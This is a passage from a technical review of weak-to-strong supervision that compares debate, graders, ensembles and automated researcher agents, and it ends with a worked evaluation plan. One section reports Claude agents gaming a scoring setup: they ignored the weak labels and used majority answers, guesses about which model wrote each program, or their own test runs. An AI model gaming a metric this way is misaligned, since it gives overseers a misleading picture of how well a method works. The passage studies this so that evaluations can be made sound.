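Adjusting win rates for answer length can change which model appears to benefit more from a method. Zhou and colleagues report win rates for the same responses with and without this adjustment. With it, search guided by Zephyr raised gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's win rate by 4.1 points and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's by 3.5. Without it, the GPT model gained only 2 points and the Llama model just over 6.

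### Debate's 45% with a different floor

PGR has a similar problem, because it depends on the floor. Kenton and colleagues' 45% starts from the peak of the run without a critic, whereas the usual floor is the weak supervisor. Here that was the judge, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. With that floor, debate's PGR is

$$\frac{74.74-66.70}{77.30-66.70} = \frac{8.04}{10.60} \approx 76\%$$

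and the run without a critic also has a substantial PGR:

$$\frac{72.63-66.70}{77.30-66.70} = \frac{5.93}{10.60} \approx 56\%$$

These two percentages are recalculations made for this comparison from the published accuracies. Kenton and colleagues report only the 45%.

| Floor | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the run without a critic (72.6%) | 0% | 45% |
| The judge's own accuracy (66.7%) | 56% | 76% |

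Both floors are legitimate. The 45% measures what the critic added to ordinary training with a judge, while the 76% measures how far the whole procedure took the model past its supervisor. Most of that progress happened without a critic, so quoting 76% as the benefit of debate would be misleading.

The choice of floor also changes how much a small error in accuracy affects PGR. With the original floor, the gap is 4.7 points of accuracy, so a one-point error in debate's peak moves PGR by 21 points. With the judge as floor, the same error moves it by 9 points. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other scores stayed the same, PGR would be 23% with the original floor and 66% with the judge as floor.

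The 76% is still not fully comparable with a PGR for weak labels. The judge's 66.7% measures how well it solves problems, but in the experiment it checked solutions, which may be easier or harder. A weak labeller's accuracy directly measures the quality of its labels.

### Controls for a fair test

Accuracy before and after using a method is not enough to show that the method worked. A fair test also needs the following controls:

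- The strong model with a good prompt and no weak supervision. Wen and colleagues used a highly optimized prompt that Anthropic already uses for its own pretrained models. A careless prompt lowers the baseline and makes any method look better.
- A majority vote with the same number of samples, wherever answers can be compared.
- An equal compute budget. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-*n* as many candidates as the search, 16 for the 7B and 8B models and 4 for the others. That is a good start, although it leaves out the small models' repeated scoring.
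- The weak supervisor working alone. If it does as well as the supervised strong model, the team could simply use the supervisor.
- Correct labels that played no part in tuning, including the choice of when to stop.

Comparing against a majority vote can greatly change how much of a gain is credited to the grader. Sun and colleagues' 34B writer solved 24.8% of the test problems with a single answer and 52.5% with the grader, a gain of about 28 points. Majority voting without a grader accounts for 16 of those points with 16 samples and 21 with 256.

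Compute is harder to equalize in training. Kenton and colleagues note that debate takes more steps to reach its peak, and that giving the solver and critic separate parameters would double the memory needed. A stricter comparison would give the judge in the run without a critic the same extra compute, for instance by collecting more votes on each answer or allowing longer reasoning. If that closed the gap, improving the judge would be simpler than adding a critic.

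Correct labels can also affect results through small technical choices. Canavan and colleagues compared several classifiers that learn from a model's activations without any labels. Such a classifier can separate statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. They labeled the groups in whichever way scored better against the correct labels, and chose the layer of the model in a similar way. This is reasonable when comparing classifiers, but a team without labels would have to make both choices some other way.

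The final comparison should measure the strong model, because more accurate labels don't always produce a better student. Sang and colleagues built two ensembles from GPT-2 medium. The first combined classifiers attached to different layers and reached 71.9% accuracy. The second combined models trained on different samples of the data and reached 71.4%, but its labels produced slightly better students. GPT-2 large reached 72.7% with the second ensemble's labels and 72.1% with the first's, while GPT-2 XL reached 73.8% and 73.1% respectively. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to choose a labelling method on label accuracy alone.

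### Studies that compare several methods

No known study tests all four methods under the same conditions. The closest is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen and colleagues ran five human-tuned baselines with one weak model and one strong model. Four of these were prompting, training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, and eliciting the strong model's own judgements without labels. The fifth used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one, which resembles debate except that no opponent argues the other side.

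Each baseline was tested on three yes-or-no tasks: choosing the better of two chat responses, checking mathematical solutions and checking programs. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was different or harder. For programs, the training problems were easy to medium, and those in the second test set were medium-hard to very hard. Most baselines had a PGR of only about 20%.

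Nine Claude agents later raised the best PGR on chat responses from 23% to 97% and found many methods along the way. The successful methods have much in common, as four of them show.

| What the method does | PGR |
|---|---|
| Finds a pattern in the strong model's activations that separates better from worse responses, trains mainly on weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the model until its choices stay the same when the two responses swap places | 93% |
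| Estimates where the weak model tends to err, and combines its labels with the strong model's own preferences | 78% |
| Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label | 75% |
| Softens the labels of examples that the strong model finds hard to learn | 62% |

All four use the strong model to decide which weak labels to trust, as do co-supervised learning and the filters described earlier. All of these methods are at risk when the weak and strong models make the same mistake.

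It also helps explain why some of the agents' methods didn't transfer. The second-best method, which worked on mathematics but made coding worse, relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. The method that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 also depended on the strong model's preferences. Anthropic's summary of the study calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 78%. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the 97% method would do in production.

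Giving each agent a different starting direction mattered a great deal. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the model on its own labels, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

Some of the agents' high scores did not come from weak supervision. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. A majority-vote baseline would have shown how much of the gap this strategy closes by itself. In coding, some agents grouped the programs by which model had probably written them and learned which groups were usually correct. Others wrote tests and ran the programs.

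The second test sets didn't expose these shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Limiting the number of scored submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method found this way on entirely new datasets. The same advice applies to automated searches with other goals, such as the search in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) for ways to reduce deception and sycophancy.

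In a second comparison, Canavan and colleagues tested easy-to-hard classifiers against methods that use no labels. They only prompted models or trained classifiers on activations, without fine-tuning, so their results don't cover the full methods. The ranking depended on the data. In the test with safe and malicious commands, when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard classifier reached 87% with the 70B model, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8B model and a balanced training set, a method without labels reached 75% and beat the easy-to-hard classifier. Combining the two approaches helped in some cases but was not reliable either.

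Sang and colleagues tried both debate and ensembles, but with different models, so their results can't show which approach is better.

### A worked case

Suppose a team has a new strong model, an older model that can act as judge, 3,000 solved easy problems and 20,000 unsolved hard ones, but no specialist teachers. The problems have short final answers, which a program can check only against an answer key.

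A team should first pay experts to solve 300 of the hard problems. It should use 100 of these to compare methods and reserve the other 200 for the final test only.

Next, the team sorts the solved problems by how often a few existing models get them right. Kordi and colleagues found that training helps mainly at nearby levels of difficulty, so the team trains its grader on a range of difficulties up to a cut-off and holds back the hardest 600 problems for testing.

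If the grader works on those 600, the team samples 16 answers from the strong model for each of the 100 development problems. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Hard problems solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Older model alone | 22 |
| Strong model, one answer | 40 |
| Strong model, majority vote | 52 |
| Strong model, weighted vote with the grader | 55 |
| At least one of the 16 answers is right | 70 |

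The grader accounts for 3 solved problems here, not 15. The last row shows how much selection could still improve. On 18 problems, the right answer was among the samples but lost the majority vote, and a better judge might find it. On the other 30 problems that majority voting missed, none of the samples was right, so a better selection method can't help.

The team then tests a single critique on the 600 solved problems, where it can score every verdict, and applies the two checks in step 4 above. If the critique helps, the team could reduce the number of judge calls by using the judge only on problems where the grader's two leading answers have similar totals. None of the experiments above tested this combination, so the team first needs to confirm that it works on the development problems.

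Finally, the team compares its best method with the majority vote on the 200 locked problems. Suppose the two choose different answers on many problems, but there are only 20 where one is right and the other wrong. The new method is right on 13 of these and the vote on 7. That makes the new method 3 points more accurate overall, but 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The team should keep the majority vote for now, or pay for more solved hard problems.

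A clear win would justify trying reinforcement learning on the unsolved problems, with the better of the two scorers as the reward. If the judge is the better scorer, the critic needs a word limit. The team would check accuracy on the development problems at fixed intervals and stop if the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team would also need a new locked set, because the first one would have influenced the decision to train.

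The plan changes if the hard problems require long proofs or software designs. The team can't take a majority vote on these, and a grader trained on final answers has no comparable answer to score. The team would need labels for the individual steps of the easy solutions, and would test the critique first.
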